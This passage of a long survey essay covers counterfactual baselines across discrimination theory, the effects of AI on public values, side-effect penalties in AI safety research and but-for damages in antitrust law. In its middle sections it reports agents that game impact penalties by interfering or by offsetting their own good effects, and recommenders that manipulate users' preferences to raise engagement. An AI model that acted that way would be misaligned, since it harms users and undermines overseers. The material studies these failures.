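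Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the association between men and maths is part of what sex means in our society. If as many women as men applied to maths, being a woman would no longer mean the same thing, so we can't assume that admissions officers would respond to it in the same way. They compare sex with a trait like attached earlobes. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them is being irrational. Rejecting them would be discrimination of the familiar kind only if society also steered such people away from maths and treated them as less suited to it. An analyst who removes those social patterns to isolate the trait also removes what made the trait a concern.

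Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, add that these counterfactuals are underspecified. To assess "if Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied admission", somebody has to say what being Latina is, who decided that, and which worlds are similar enough to ours to count. Kasirzadeh and Smart think that perhaps the only theory of race that lets us change it on its own is a biological one, which they consider scientifically outdated. They describe the test as keeping Nora's other features the same, which isn't quite right, since Kusner and colleagues let anything that race influences change with it. But Kasirzadeh and Smart also ask how anyone knows what race does not influence, and nobody can learn that from the graph, because its author has to know it before drawing the graph.

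### Replies

One reply is to change perceived race rather than race, a proposal that Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, attributes to Greiner and Rubin. It suits a 2004 experiment in which researchers sent employers similar CVs with stereotypically black or white names and compared callback rates. But an employer's perception today can't explain why an applicant has fewer qualifications after years of worse schooling. Kohler-Hausmann also objects that if race is a complex social status, perceiving someone's race means perceiving that whole status. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*, note that researchers commonly treat the effect of perceived race as equivalent to a legal category of discrimination, so the researchers' estimates could decide whether a claim succeeds in court.

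Sen and Wasow proposed in 2016 that race is a bundle of sticks, such as skin colour, name and neighbourhood, some of which an experimenter can change separately. Weinberger replies that this doesn't tell us which sticks belong in the bundle or why changing one of them tests for racial discrimination. The CV experiment used names from which employers would infer race. It left out names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are disproportionately African American, because people in a survey didn't recognise them as such.

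Another approach keeps the graph but counts only some of its paths, which gives a path-specific effect. In the Berkeley case, one would first decide whether the path through choice of department is fair. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) describes researchers who keep only the effects along paths they consider fair. This approach makes the value judgement explicit, but it still starts by flipping race at the top of the graph, so it doesn't answer the objection about modularity.

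Weinberger's defence relies on signals. Kohler-Hausmann imagined a society in which Royals wear purple capes and everyone else steps off the pavement for them. If an experimenter puts a cape on a commoner and people step aside, this shows that they treat Royals differently, although it doesn't make the commoner a Royal or explain why Royals have privileges. The cape works as a signal because it reliably indicates a status that exists independently of it. Similarly, race could be socially constructed and impossible to switch even if its signals are easy to change.

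Weinberger concedes that this has limits. After the first presidential debate of 2016, academics staged a version in which a man played Hillary Clinton and a woman played Donald Trump, using the original words and gestures. Many in the audience disliked the male Clinton, partly because he smiled so much. But people judge a smile differently depending on who is smiling, so the result doesn't show that Clinton had not suffered from being a woman. A fair test would have to adjust the smiles, then the gestures, and perhaps the jokes. Weinberger accepts that once the list of adjustments becomes open-ended, the causal question loses its meaning, because we can no longer distinguish it from the question of how society treats men and women in general.

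Recent work accepts parts of the objection but doesn't settle it. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) accepts that race and sex are social constructs and concludes that a person's other attributes should change with them. It would compare a woman who was refused a loan with men who have the income she would probably have had as a man, rather than with men who have her income. That comparison is more realistic, but it still needs a causal model in which sex is a separate variable. In *Social Dependence*, a forthcoming article, Bernstein considers remarks such as a woman's claim that a meeting would have gone more smoothly for her if she had been a man. Bernstein thinks many of these remarks suppose something impossible and that some are still true and informative. Even if that is right, we would still need a way to tell which ones are true. In the talk *Racial difference and difference-making*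 (April 2026), Hu still saw a tension between defining race by a great many social differences, as scholars do, and treating it as a cause, which is supposed to make a difference when other things are equal.

### How far this applies to AI

AI is much easier to separate from its surroundings than race is. Chatbots have launch dates, some people don't use them, and we can measure how quickly others took them up. In October 2022, a society much like ours existed without ChatGPT, and we can look up what its members thought about marriage, crime and taxes. We have no similar record of what Americans thought before race shaped their society.

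The objection applies where AI has become part of what people value. Wide effects alone aren't enough. A volcanic eruption can ruin harvests, empty towns and turn people to religion, and it still makes sense to ask what would have happened without it. Similarly, if translators lose their jobs to AI and come to value security more, AI and the new value are separate things, even if the link between them is hard to estimate.

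This may already be true of the condolence letter. In 2021, a letter "somebody else wrote" would have meant one written by a friend or a card company, but many people would now think of a chatbot. If 40 percent accept such a letter and 35 percent would have done so without AI, the 5-point difference partly reflects the change in what the question means. A developer could ask only about letters written by a friend, which would mean nearly the same thing with or without AI, but this would leave out the letters that AI made common.

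Problems like this will become more common if schools, employers and the media reorganise around AI. Suppose that by 2045 pupils do all their written work with AI, and teachers grade them on how well they direct and check it. In a survey, 70 percent of adults say it is important for children to do their own work. Even if we estimated that 80 percent would say so without AI, the difference wouldn't show that AI made people care less about effort, because "their own work" would now include work done with AI. The meanings of "being well informed" and "being good at one's job" could change in the same way.

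Weinberger's point about open-ended lists gives a rough way to judge when the comparison stops making sense. If the world without AI branches off in November 2022, removing chatbots for a 2023 survey would mean changing a few products, some homework rules and a lot of news coverage. For a 2045 survey, it might mean replacing the curriculum, most office jobs and the way people meet, and each replacement would require others. At that point, asking what AI did to people's values is hardly different from asking how societies with AI differ from societies without it. This won't happen in any particular year, and it will happen sooner for some values than for others. For example, views on schoolwork may stop being comparable long before views on murder do.

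### Opinions about AI itself

The comparison fails for opinions about AI because people in a society without AI would have no such opinions to compare, as with the question of deleting a chatbot. Suppose 30 percent of adults think it is fine to treat an AI companion as a romantic partner, 50 percent think it is wrong and 20 percent are unsure. If we enter zeros for a society that never had such companions, AI raised approval by 30 points and disapproval by 50, which shows only that the subject came up. Counting everyone there as unsure is no better, since being unsure is different from never having thought about the question. A developer who discounted every opinion that depended on AI would have to discount all of these, including the opinion that AI companions are harmful.

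How many views about AI people would hold in the baseline society depends on the subject and on which systems are missing. Banks were using software to score loan applications long before chatbots, so a world without chatbots would still contain people who resented being refused a loan by a computer. Fewer people would have a view on AI companions, though some companion apps existed before 2022. On machine welfare, the question of whether AI systems can be harmed in a way that matters morally, there would be some philosophers and a good deal of science fiction, but the opinions people form from films about robots are about fictional robots.

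If people who have never had an AI companion were asked to judge one from a description, their answers would depend on the wording, so they wouldn't reliably show how a society without AI would judge it. "A program that imitates affection so that customers keep paying" and "a patient listener for people who live alone" can describe the same product. A longer description would be fairer, and so would a month's trial, but after the trial they would no longer be living in a society without AI.

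A more promising substitute is to start from values that exist in both worlds, such as honesty, concern for lonely people and the right to challenge a decision. These help with automated decisions; someone who thinks people should be told why they were refused a benefit will probably think so whether an official or a computer refused it. They help less with AI companions, because a person who cares about both honesty and loneliness still has to decide which matters more when a machine comforts someone by pretending to love them. They hardly help with machine welfare. Nearly everyone opposes needless suffering, but a developer can't work out from that whether a language model can suffer.

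These are also the questions on which developers most need guidance. They may well want to know whether an AI companion should say "I love you", or whether it matters how a company treats its models, but they hardly need to imagine a society without AI to learn that the public opposes murder. Influence is a strong worry here too, because users may form their views on machine welfare partly from what chatbots say about themselves, and a company may profit if customers believe its product cares about them.

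A developer can still study this influence by changing what the AI says instead of removing the AI. Suppose half the users of a companion app get a version that says it misses them, and the other half get the same version without such remarks. If 40 percent of the first group and 25 percent of the second come to think it would be wrong to delete the companion, the remarks account for about 15 percentage points. Both groups know what an AI companion is, so both can have an opinion about deleting one. The result shows how much the product's claims about itself changed users' opinions, but not what they would have thought if AI companions had never existed.

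## What happens when an AI system is scored against a world where it did nothing?

Both versions of the companion app include the AI and differ in what it says. By contrast, researchers who study side effects (unwanted changes a system makes to its surroundings while doing a task) usually compare a system with an inaction policy, under which it does nothing. Theirs is the only field in which people have written such baselines as formulas, trained software agents against them and watched what the agents did.

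The early work, from about 2017 to 2021, used agents that moved around simulated grids a few squares wide and were far less capable than current language models. The mistakes it uncovered still matter because they came from the choice of baseline rather than from the agents' limitations. A more capable agent would probably exploit a bad baseline more thoroughly.

### Three baselines

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, begin with an agent that has to cross a room as fast as possible. A vase stands on the shortest path, and the agent breaks it because nobody told it not to. Programmers can't list every object an agent should leave alone, so Krakovna and colleagues subtract a general penalty for changing the world:

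score = r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

Here r is the reward for the task, s_t is the state of the world at time t and a_t is the agent's action. The baseline state is s′, d measures how far the world has moved from it, and β sets how much that distance counts. With a suitable β, the agent walks around the vase but still breaks eggs when its task is to make an omelette, because the reward outweighs the penalty.

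The simplest baseline is the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a diner. The agent only has to reach a certain square, which takes equally long whether or not it touches the sushi. Without a penalty, it usually left the dish alone. When they penalised departures from the starting state, using the distance measure they recommend, it learned to push the dish off the belt, a behaviour they call interference. It did this because the starting state can't be restored once the diner has eaten the sushi.

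The second baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing from the start. In that world the diner eats the sushi, so the agent no longer gains by interfering. But in another test, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase breaks in the inaction world, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. The agent took the vase off the belt, collected its reward, and then put the vase back on to break, a behavior called offsetting.

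The third baseline, stepwise inaction, compares the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. The agent is penalized once for saving the vase. The saved vase then becomes part of the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by breaking it. However, this baseline misses delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact a moment later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline contains a broken vase too. Krakovna and colleagues correct for this by running both worlds forward with the agent idle and comparing what happens in each. With this correction and their distance measure, the agents avoided both interference and offsetting.

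The correction still leaves a fault, which Krakovna, writing on a forum as Vika (2020), described in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will then knock over a vase indoors. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, but every later baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door behind it. Here we would want the agent to undo its own effect. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, distinguish undoing a by-product of the task, like the open door, from undoing its purpose, like the rescued vase. They found that existing baselines either allow both or prevent both.

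Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If a self-driving car stops steering on a winding road, it crashes. The stepwise baseline therefore includes a crash at every moment. Since that crash would spill any coffee in the car anyway, the car receives no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats.

### Measuring the distance

A baseline needs a measure of distance. An obvious one is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state, but this gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible change, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability instead, which measures how many possible states the agent has put out of reach:

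R(x; y) = max E[γ^N(x; y)]

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_x max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

N(x; y) is the number of steps from state x to state y, and the maximum is over everything the agent could do to get there. The discount γ makes distant states count as less reachable. If γ is 1, R is 1 for states the agent can be sure of reaching and 0 for those it can't reach at all. The second formula averages the loss of reachability over all |S| states.

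Suppose a world contains only two vases, each whole or broken, which makes four states. With both vases whole, the agent can reach all four. If it breaks one, it can no longer reach two of them, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. If it breaks both, it can no longer reach three, so the penalty is 3/4 = 0.75.

The measure can make up for a poor baseline. With γ at 1, the agent gets no penalty for lifting the vase off the belt, because it could always put the vase back. It then has no penalty to offset, even when the baseline is inaction from the start. The max in the formula also means that an agent is penalized for closing off possibilities but not for opening up new ones.

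Applied to public values, relative reachability would measure whether people can still come to hold the views they could have held without the system, not whether they hold them now. It would penalize a chatbot slightly for shifting someone's opinion if they could still change it back, but heavily for cutting them off from everyone who disagrees. This measure seems closer to what people fear from AI than the distance between two surveys. But nobody knows how to list the views a society could reach, let alone measure how easily it could reach them.

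### What the failures would look like in a society

When judging value change, the equivalent of the starting state is an old opinion survey. Suppose support for a four-day working week would have risen from 40 to 55 percent without AI. If a developer trains a chatbot to keep support near 40 percent, the chatbot scores better by talking users out of a view they were reaching on their own.

Scoring an AI system against a world where it did nothing from the start could cause offsetting, where the system undoes what it has achieved. Suppose a school uses an AI tutor that earns a reward when pupils come to enjoy reading. Most of them would still find books dull if the tutor had done nothing, so it loses points every day that they enjoy reading. Once it has collected its reward, it would score best by putting them off books again.

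Something similar could happen to a whole public if developers trained systems to bring opinion back to an estimate of V(no AI). In *Low-impact agency*, a review of this research, Naiff and Goel (2023) warn that undoing old changes may cause severe harm because people may have since made decisions based on them. Someone who chose a career or a spouse because of values that AI helped to produce would not benefit from losing those values.

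A developer who compares each new model only with keeping the previous one is using something like the stepwise baseline. If each yearly release shifts opinion by 2 points, every release passes a 3-point limit, but opinion moves 20 points in ten years. This comparison also misses delayed effects. Children who practise arguing with a chatbot might grow up less willing to compromise, but this would show only several releases later, when the baseline already included it. To apply the correction, the developer would have to forecast the children's adult values with and without each release.

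The analogy is imperfect in several ways. Agents learn interference and offsetting from a score, so these behaviours arise only if the comparison affects training or what a company earns. A researcher who only compares two surveys creates no such incentive. Unlike a vase that has been saved, pupils who have come to love reading can also say that they are glad of the change. Krakovna and colleagues also had a perfect model of what would happen on the grid if the agent did nothing, and nobody has such a model for a society.

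### Random videos as a world without influence

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) applied this approach to what people want in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They were concerned that recommender systems trained to maximise long-term engagement can increase it by making users' tastes easier to satisfy. To detect this, they needed to know how tastes would have developed without the system.

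Carroll and colleagues used a recommender that picks items at random as their baseline, and called the changes in users' tastes under it natural preference shifts. They would ideally have studied users who could see and consider everything available and had full control over how their own tastes developed, but no such users exist. Their natural-shift score measures how well the items a user chose under the real recommender would have suited the tastes that user would have developed under the random one. The score is low if the items suit only the tastes that the real recommender itself produced.

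The test used simulated users, and the table gives average totals over 1,000 runs. The long-term recommenders planned ahead, while the short-term one considered only the next choice. The penalised recommender also earned credit for items that suited users' initial tastes and their natural-shift tastes.

| Recommender | Engagement | Fit with initial tastes | Natural-shift score |
|---|---|---|---|
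| Short-term, unpenalised | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, unpenalised | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised long-term recommender got the most engagement by moving users to tastes that made their choices more predictable. The penalty reduced that engagement by almost 30 percent but raised the natural-shift score from −1.09 to 4.57. Some of this improvement is unsurprising, because the training directly rewarded the scores in the last two columns. Carroll and colleagues also designed the simulated users so that manipulating them would increase engagement, and say they can't guarantee the same results with real people.

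They also repeated the scoring without access to the users' true tastes, using a model that had learned about users only from their choices. With real users, only such estimates would be available. The unpenalised long-term recommender's estimated natural-shift score was 2.05, but its true score was −1.09. Although that estimate had the wrong sign, the estimates still ranked the penalised recommender higher. This suggests that an imperfect baseline may be good enough to compare two systems even when it can't show how far either has moved people.

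Showing people random content still influences them. The simulated users' tastes changed under the random recommender too, in the opposite direction from where the other recommenders pushed them. If 80 percent of the videos on a platform are about football, a random recommender shows its users mostly football, which hardly anybody would watch in that proportion without the platform. People also choose what to upload partly based on what earlier recommenders promoted. The random recommender therefore removes the system's selection but keeps the platform and its content.

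### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, asked more generally which of people's wants an AI system should serve if it can change those wants. They model this with a dynamic-reward decision process. In an ordinary decision process, a system chooses actions, the world changes and a fixed rule scores the result. In a dynamic-reward decision process, the scoring rule depends on the person's state of mind, θ, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the world.

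The natural reward evolution is the way θ would develop under the inaction policy, π_noop. Since chance plays a part, it is a probability distribution over whole histories of a person's states of mind:

P(θ_0, θ_1, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop)

H is the number of steps. A system influences someone if the system's own policy changes this distribution. The definition covers both good and bad influence.

In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. The original Bob wants it never to do so, even if he became a conspiracy theorist. If he became one, he would want it always to do so, even if he later stopped believing. Suppose the system maximises Bob's total satisfaction, as he feels it at each moment. It loses 100 points the first time it shows him a theory, but this makes him a believer, so it gains 100 points each time after that. By the third showing the total is positive, so the system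 turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, several of which use the inaction policy. The natural-shifts objective scores each action by the preferences the person would have had at that time without the system. This protects Bob, who would have stayed as he was, but it fails for Derek, a character adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would never pursue it without a push. Without AI he would keep the ambition, so pushing him into poetry scores better than leaving him alone. Once he is a poet he hates it and rates every further step at −10, but those ratings don't count because the objective uses only the preferences he would have had without the system.

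A developer who used V(no AI) as the alignment target could run into the same problem. A system can serve the values people would have had without it and, in the process, give them quite different values.

A stricter objective maximises satisfaction subject to the requirement that preferences evolve exactly as they would if the system did nothing. This rules out influence on preferences, but in most of the examples only a system that does nothing meets the requirement. Neither objective rewards helping people develop better preferences than they would have developed anyway, though people often use a tutor or a therapist for that kind of help.

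Carroll and colleagues therefore propose a rule that allows influence if every possible self would accept it:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ

EU_θ(π) is the total score that a person in state of mind θ would expect to give policy π. The rule requires every self the person could become to consider the system at least as good as its absence. A robust verdict also requires agreement, but across different worlds without AI rather than among different judges. The original Bob would veto any conspiracy theory, so in his case only inaction passes. If the rule were applied to a whole public, one possible self of one person could block a system that everyone else welcomed. *Constructive Alignment* objects that inaction always satisfies the rule, so the rule would probably often recommend doing nothing.

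All these definitions assume that doing nothing is a definite action. Carroll and colleagues concede that it is hard to say what this means in practice, but they find the assumption useful for theoretical analysis. They advise particular caution about influence in settings where inaction is hardest to define. They also point out that the same numbers can apply to influence most people would welcome, such as an AI introducing Bob to exercise, which he dreads at first and then loves. The distance from natural evolution is the same in both stories, so we can't use it to tell which kind of influence we should prevent.

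### Removing the incentive instead of the effect

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to ensure that a system gains nothing by changing preferences, though they don't require preferences to stay the same. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and people would find it hard to say how it should be. They suggest political beliefs as an example.

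Their method scores each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default action. For action a and default action ā, the score is

U(a, Z_ā)

where U is the total reward and Z_ā is the delicate part as it would have been under the default. Changing people's preferences no longer improves the score, because the calculation never uses the changed preferences. As in the path-specific approach to discrimination, some causal paths count and others don't.

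In one test, an agent earns points for reaching an ice cream. The long way earns 1 point, because the ice cream melts before the agent arrives. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues treat the person's position as delicate and score the agent as if the person had stayed on the path, so it takes the long way. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. The method stops an agent from changing something delicate as a means to an end, but not from benefiting when the change happens anyway.

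Experiments can't measure the effects this method needs, except within a single time step. Suppose a good film recommendation makes a user more likely to come back tomorrow. Coming back leads to more clicks, which the score should count. It also shapes the user's later tastes, but the score should use the tastes the user would have had without the recommendation. So the calculation needs the same person to have come back, for the clicks, and not to have come back, for the tastes, and no experiment can put one person in both conditions. Developers can compute the score in a simulation or estimate it under further assumptions, but the result is only as good as the simulation or the assumptions.

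Removing a system's incentive to change preferences also doesn't stop it from changing them. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated news recommender, where users grow more interested in whatever they see. Preferences drifted more slowly than with ordinary training, and the recommendations stayed about as accurate. But preferences still drifted, as they did even when the system chose articles at random. The method is safe only if preferences are what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that a system with no incentive to change them is unlikely to do harm. That stability can't be assumed, because the chatbots that Rahman and colleagues instructed not to advocate values still shifted people's priorities.

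### Budgets and other recent baselines

Later work has mostly kept the idea of a baseline and looked for more suitable ones. The influence budget in *Constructive Alignment* caps the gap between people's expected preferences under the system's policy, π, and under a reference policy, π_0. In symbols, the gap at time t is

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

The total is capped at B, and each gap must also stay within δ_max. *Constructive Alignment* presents this second limit as a check on the speed of change, but the formula limits how large the gap can be at any moment, not how fast it grows.

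The reference can be something other than inaction, and *Constructive Alignment* suggests that in education it might be a human tutor. Suppose a pupil's interest in maths, on a scale from 0 to 10, would reach 7 with an AI tutor, 6 with a human tutor and 3 with no tutor. If δ_max is 2, the AI tutor passes against the human tutor, where the gap is 1, but fails against no tutor, where the gap is 4. The human reference seems more sensible here, because a tutor is meant to change the pupil. *Constructive Alignment* also considers a no-intervention baseline inadequate where people are already on a path that involves harm, such as addiction or discrimination.

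The budget still has some of the earlier problems. It adds up the gap at every step, so a lasting change uses more of the budget than a brief one, and a system can stay within the limit by undoing what it achieved, as the agent did with the vase. The budget also compares expected preferences, so opposite changes can cancel out. A system that is equally likely to make someone a fanatical supporter or a fanatical opponent of a cause could leave the average unchanged and use none of the budget.

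Older baselines are still in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses stepwise inaction because it doesn't penalize an agent for doing nothing or penalize it repeatedly for one action. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on a successor to relative reachability that measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a range of other goals. The paper's method adjusts the weight of the penalty as the system runs rather than fixing it in advance, with a formal guarantee on how often the system breaks its limits.

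*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) puts a price on the side effects of AI agents and has a contract define "doing nothing" beforehand, so that the operator can't choose a favorable default after seeing the price. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) distinguishes baselines for measuring how much a system changed from baselines for judging how well it performed. It describes a proposal of the second kind that compares an agent with one that hands every decision to a human. This comparison, like the one with a human tutor, shows what AI adds to human work, but neither shows what people would value if they had received no help.

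### From one idle system to a society without AI

All these baselines switch off one system and leave the rest of the world as it is. Even switching off one system can be ambiguous. Lindner and colleagues note that an idle system differs from one that nobody ever deployed, because its presence alone can affect the world. For example, people who open a chatbot and get no reply are in a different position from people who have never heard of chatbots.

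The difference is much larger for a society, because other systems would replace one that did nothing. Suppose two chatbots influence opinion in the same way, and 50 percent of the public supports some policy. If either company had never released its chatbot, its users would have gone to the other, and support would still be 50 percent. Without either chatbot, support would be 40 percent. Each company can correctly report that its system had no effect compared with inaction, although together the two systems raised support by 10 points. Adding up the effects of individual systems therefore doesn't give the effect of AI. The two comparisons can even differ in sign, as they did in the model of personal assistants.

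Even with a perfect forecast of a world without AI, some differences from that world shouldn't count towards a system's impact. Tiny acts can eventually change the weather and who is born, so Naiff and Goel conclude that a measure of impact should count only effects that the system could to some extent have predicted. This makes sense for judging a system's conduct, since it isn't to blame for effects it couldn't have predicted. But a low score then doesn't show that the world would have been much the same without the system.

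Carroll and colleagues think their model could extend to a society if θ stood for the combined preferences of its members. The inaction policy would then have to cover every AI system from the branch point onwards. The model would also have to predict what people, companies and governments would have done without those systems. The programmers of the sushi restaurant could simply write the equivalent behaviour into the code.

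## How do courts reconstruct a market without the wrongdoing?

Judges regularly have to decide how a market would have developed if a company had obeyed the law, often in antitrust cases, which concern conduct that harms competition. For example, if several companies form a cartel by secretly agreeing to charge high prices, their customers can sue for what they overpaid. To calculate that amount, someone has to work out what the price would have been without the agreement.

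Allen, Brain and Lacerda (2025), in *Reference Guide on Estimation of Economic Damages*, describe the usual approach. Their guide is a chapter in the fourth edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which American judges consult about expert testimony. Damages are the claimant's economic position in the but-for world minus its actual position. For a cartel's customer, that comes to

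damages = (price paid − but-for price) × quantity bought

The European Commission's *Quantifying Harm in Actions for Damages Based on Breaches of Article 101* (2011) gives European judges similar advice. This was a draft, but Wolters Kluwer's *Actions for damages* describes the final 2013 guide as essentially the same document. In 2024, the French courts of appeal's *How are damages assessed and apportioned in cases of anti-competitive practices* still referred judges to that guide. The Commission accepts that the harm has no single "true" value, only best estimates that rest on assumptions.

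### Four ways to estimate the missing price

The before-and-after method compares prices during the cartel with prices in the same market before it began or after it ended. An expert usually fits a statistical model to prices from the unaffected period, then uses it to predict the but-for price, meaning the price in the cartel years had there been no cartel. The prediction goes wrong if the model leaves out an important influence on prices. Suppose bad news about a product's health effects reduced demand while the cartel was running. The news would have lowered the price even without the cartel, so a model that omits it overestimates the but-for price and underestimates the damages.

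Adding a factor to the prediction can also cause errors if the wrongdoing changed that factor. A cartel of flour mills that sells less flour buys less grain, which may make grain cheaper. If an expert then uses the lower grain price to predict the but-for price of flour, the prediction will be too low because it includes part of the cartel's effect. An estimate of what people would value in a society without AI has the same problem if it relies on their actual incomes and AI has changed those incomes.

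It can be hard to tell which period was unaffected. The European Commission notes that cartels often seem to have started before the date in the official finding. Prices can also stay high after a cartel ends, because the companies may have learned enough about one another to coordinate without an illegal agreement. A German court found that one cartel was still influencing prices during the five months after it ended.

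The yardstick method compares the affected market with a similar one over the same period, such as the same product in another region. It accounts for changes over time that affect both markets, but not for lasting differences between them. If flour has always cost more in one region because rents are higher there, a cartel didn't cause that gap.

A difference-in-differences estimate combines the two methods by comparing price changes, for example between a region where a cartel operates and one where it doesn't.

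| Region | Price before | Price during the cartel | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartel | 100 | 130 | 30 |
| Comparison | 100 | 112 | 12 |

overcharge = (130 − 100) − (112 − 100) = 18

A before-and-after comparison would count the whole rise of 30 as the cartel's effect. Prices in the comparison region rose by 12, which suggests that prices would have risen by that much anyway, perhaps because grain became more expensive. If the comparison region had started at 90 and risen to 102, a yardstick comparison of the two regions' prices during the cartel would put the effect at 28, but the difference in differences would still be 18. The calculation assumes that prices in the two regions would have changed by the same amount without the cartel. Nobody can observe this, but it is more plausible if prices in the two regions moved similarly before the cartel.

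The fourth method, simulation, is for cases without a good comparison. An expert builds a model of how buyers and sellers behave, fits it to the actual market, removes the unlawful conduct and calculates the resulting price. The answer can depend heavily on how the model represents buyers. Allen and colleagues give the example of a brand-name drug facing new, cheaper generic copies. A simple model predicts that the drug's price will fall, but the price could rise if price-conscious patients switch to the copies and the remaining customers are loyal enough to the brand to pay more. Wolters Kluwer doubts that simulations will ever be very useful in litigation, because they need so many assumptions.

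### When the cartel affects the comparison

The estimate of 18 also assumes that the cartel had no effect on the comparison region. Suppose 4 points of the 12-point rise there happened because mills outside the cartel saw prices rising next door and raised their own. Without the cartel, the comparison price would have risen by only 8 points, so the overcharge is 30 − 8 = 22 points. The first estimate was too low because it treated part of the cartel's effect as something that would have happened anyway.

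When a cartel raises prices, companies outside it can charge more too, which lawyers call umbrella pricing. ÖBB-Infrastruktur, which runs Austria's railway network, had bought some lifts from members of a lift cartel and others from companies outside it. It sued the cartel's members for about €1.8 million that it believed it had overpaid to the outsiders. In *Kone AG and Others v ÖBB-Infrastruktur AG* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide whether cartel members could be made to pay for prices that other companies had set. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2014) explains that, under the ruling, EU countries may not categorically exclude such claims. A claimant must still show that the cartel was liable to push up outsiders' prices in that market, and that its members could not have overlooked this.

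A comparison contaminated in this way can still be useful. The European Commission suggests that a claimant can rely on a neighbouring market that the cartel may have influenced, as long as the claimant presents the result as a minimum. In the example, the claimant could safely say that the overcharge was at least 18.

This works because economists have good reason to think that a cartel raises its neighbours' prices. If the cartel had instead lowered the comparison price by 4, that price would have risen by 16 without the cartel, and the overcharge would be 14 rather than 18. With values, the direction of the influence is much less certain. People who avoid chatbots may pick up opinions from friends who use them, which would hide part of AI's effect, or they may react against those opinions, which would exaggerate it. The difference between users and non-users can't be treated as a minimum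 estimate of AI's effect unless someone shows which way the influence runs.

### Removing only the unlawful part

An antitrust but-for world removes the unlawful conduct but keeps the accused company and everything it did lawfully. In *Comcast Corp. v. Behrend* (2013), cable subscribers around Philadelphia claimed that Comcast had raised their bills by reducing competition in four ways. Their expert estimated the damage from all four together at about $876 million. The trial court then allowed the subscribers to pursue only one of these claims as a group, that Comcast had deterred rivals from building competing cable networks. The Supreme Court ruled that they could not use the estimate to proceed as a class, because a damages model must measure only the harm from the conduct at issue, and theirs didn't separate that harm from the rest.

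The expert also has to say what the company would have done instead. Allen and colleagues imagine a photocopier company whose long-term contracts unlawfully keep customers from switching. A rival calculates its losses by assuming there would have been no contracts at all. The company replies that it would have used legal medium-term contracts, and that the rival would then have won far fewer customers. Choosing between these assumptions is partly a legal question, so more market data can't settle it.

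Separating unlawful acts from lawful ones can have strange results. Suppose a company ruins a competitor through restrictive contracts and by buying up other firms, and either would have been enough to ruin it. If both are illegal, the damages are the full value of the ruined business. If only the contracts are illegal, the damages are zero, because the lawful purchases would have ruined it anyway. The same pattern appeared with the two chatbots, where switching off either one alone had no effect on opinion. With ten disputed acts, an expert would need more than 1,000 studies to cover every combination that a jury might find unlawful.

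Courts don't always compensate a loss that somebody caused. If two companies merge and become more efficient, a third may lose customers, but it can't recover this loss under antitrust law because the loss came from stronger competition, which the law is meant to encourage.

### Who bears the uncertainty

A claimant normally has to prove the amount of its loss with reasonable certainty. If courts applied this rule strictly, companies could escape paying by causing harm that is hard to measure. The Supreme Court addressed this problem in *Story Parchment Co. v. Paterson Parchment Paper Co.* (1931). Established makers of parchment paper had conspired to cut their prices and drive out a newcomer. An appeals court threw out the newcomer's award as speculative because nobody could say exactly what prices would have been without the conspiracy. The Supreme Court restored the award, ruling that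 a claimant must show with certainty that the wrong caused damage but may estimate the amount.

*Bigelow v. RKO Radio Pictures* (1946) shows how rough the estimate can be. Film distributors had conspired to give other Chicago cinemas new films before the Jackson Park Theatre could show them. Its owners offered two measures of their loss. A rival cinema that got the films earlier had taken in about $116,000 more, and the Jackson Park's own receipts had dropped by about $126,000 compared with earlier years. The jury awarded $120,000. The comparison with the rival was flawed because the unlawful system had favoured that cinema, which might have earned less in a free market. The Supreme Court accepted the evidence anyway, reasoning that the wrongdoers had created the uncertainty and should bear its risk. A jury still may not simply guess.

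Under a European Union law passed in 2014, courts presume that a cartel caused harm unless somebody proves otherwise, but they still have to estimate the amount. Oxera's *The EU draft Damages Actions Directive* (2018) describes the 2013 proposal that became this law.

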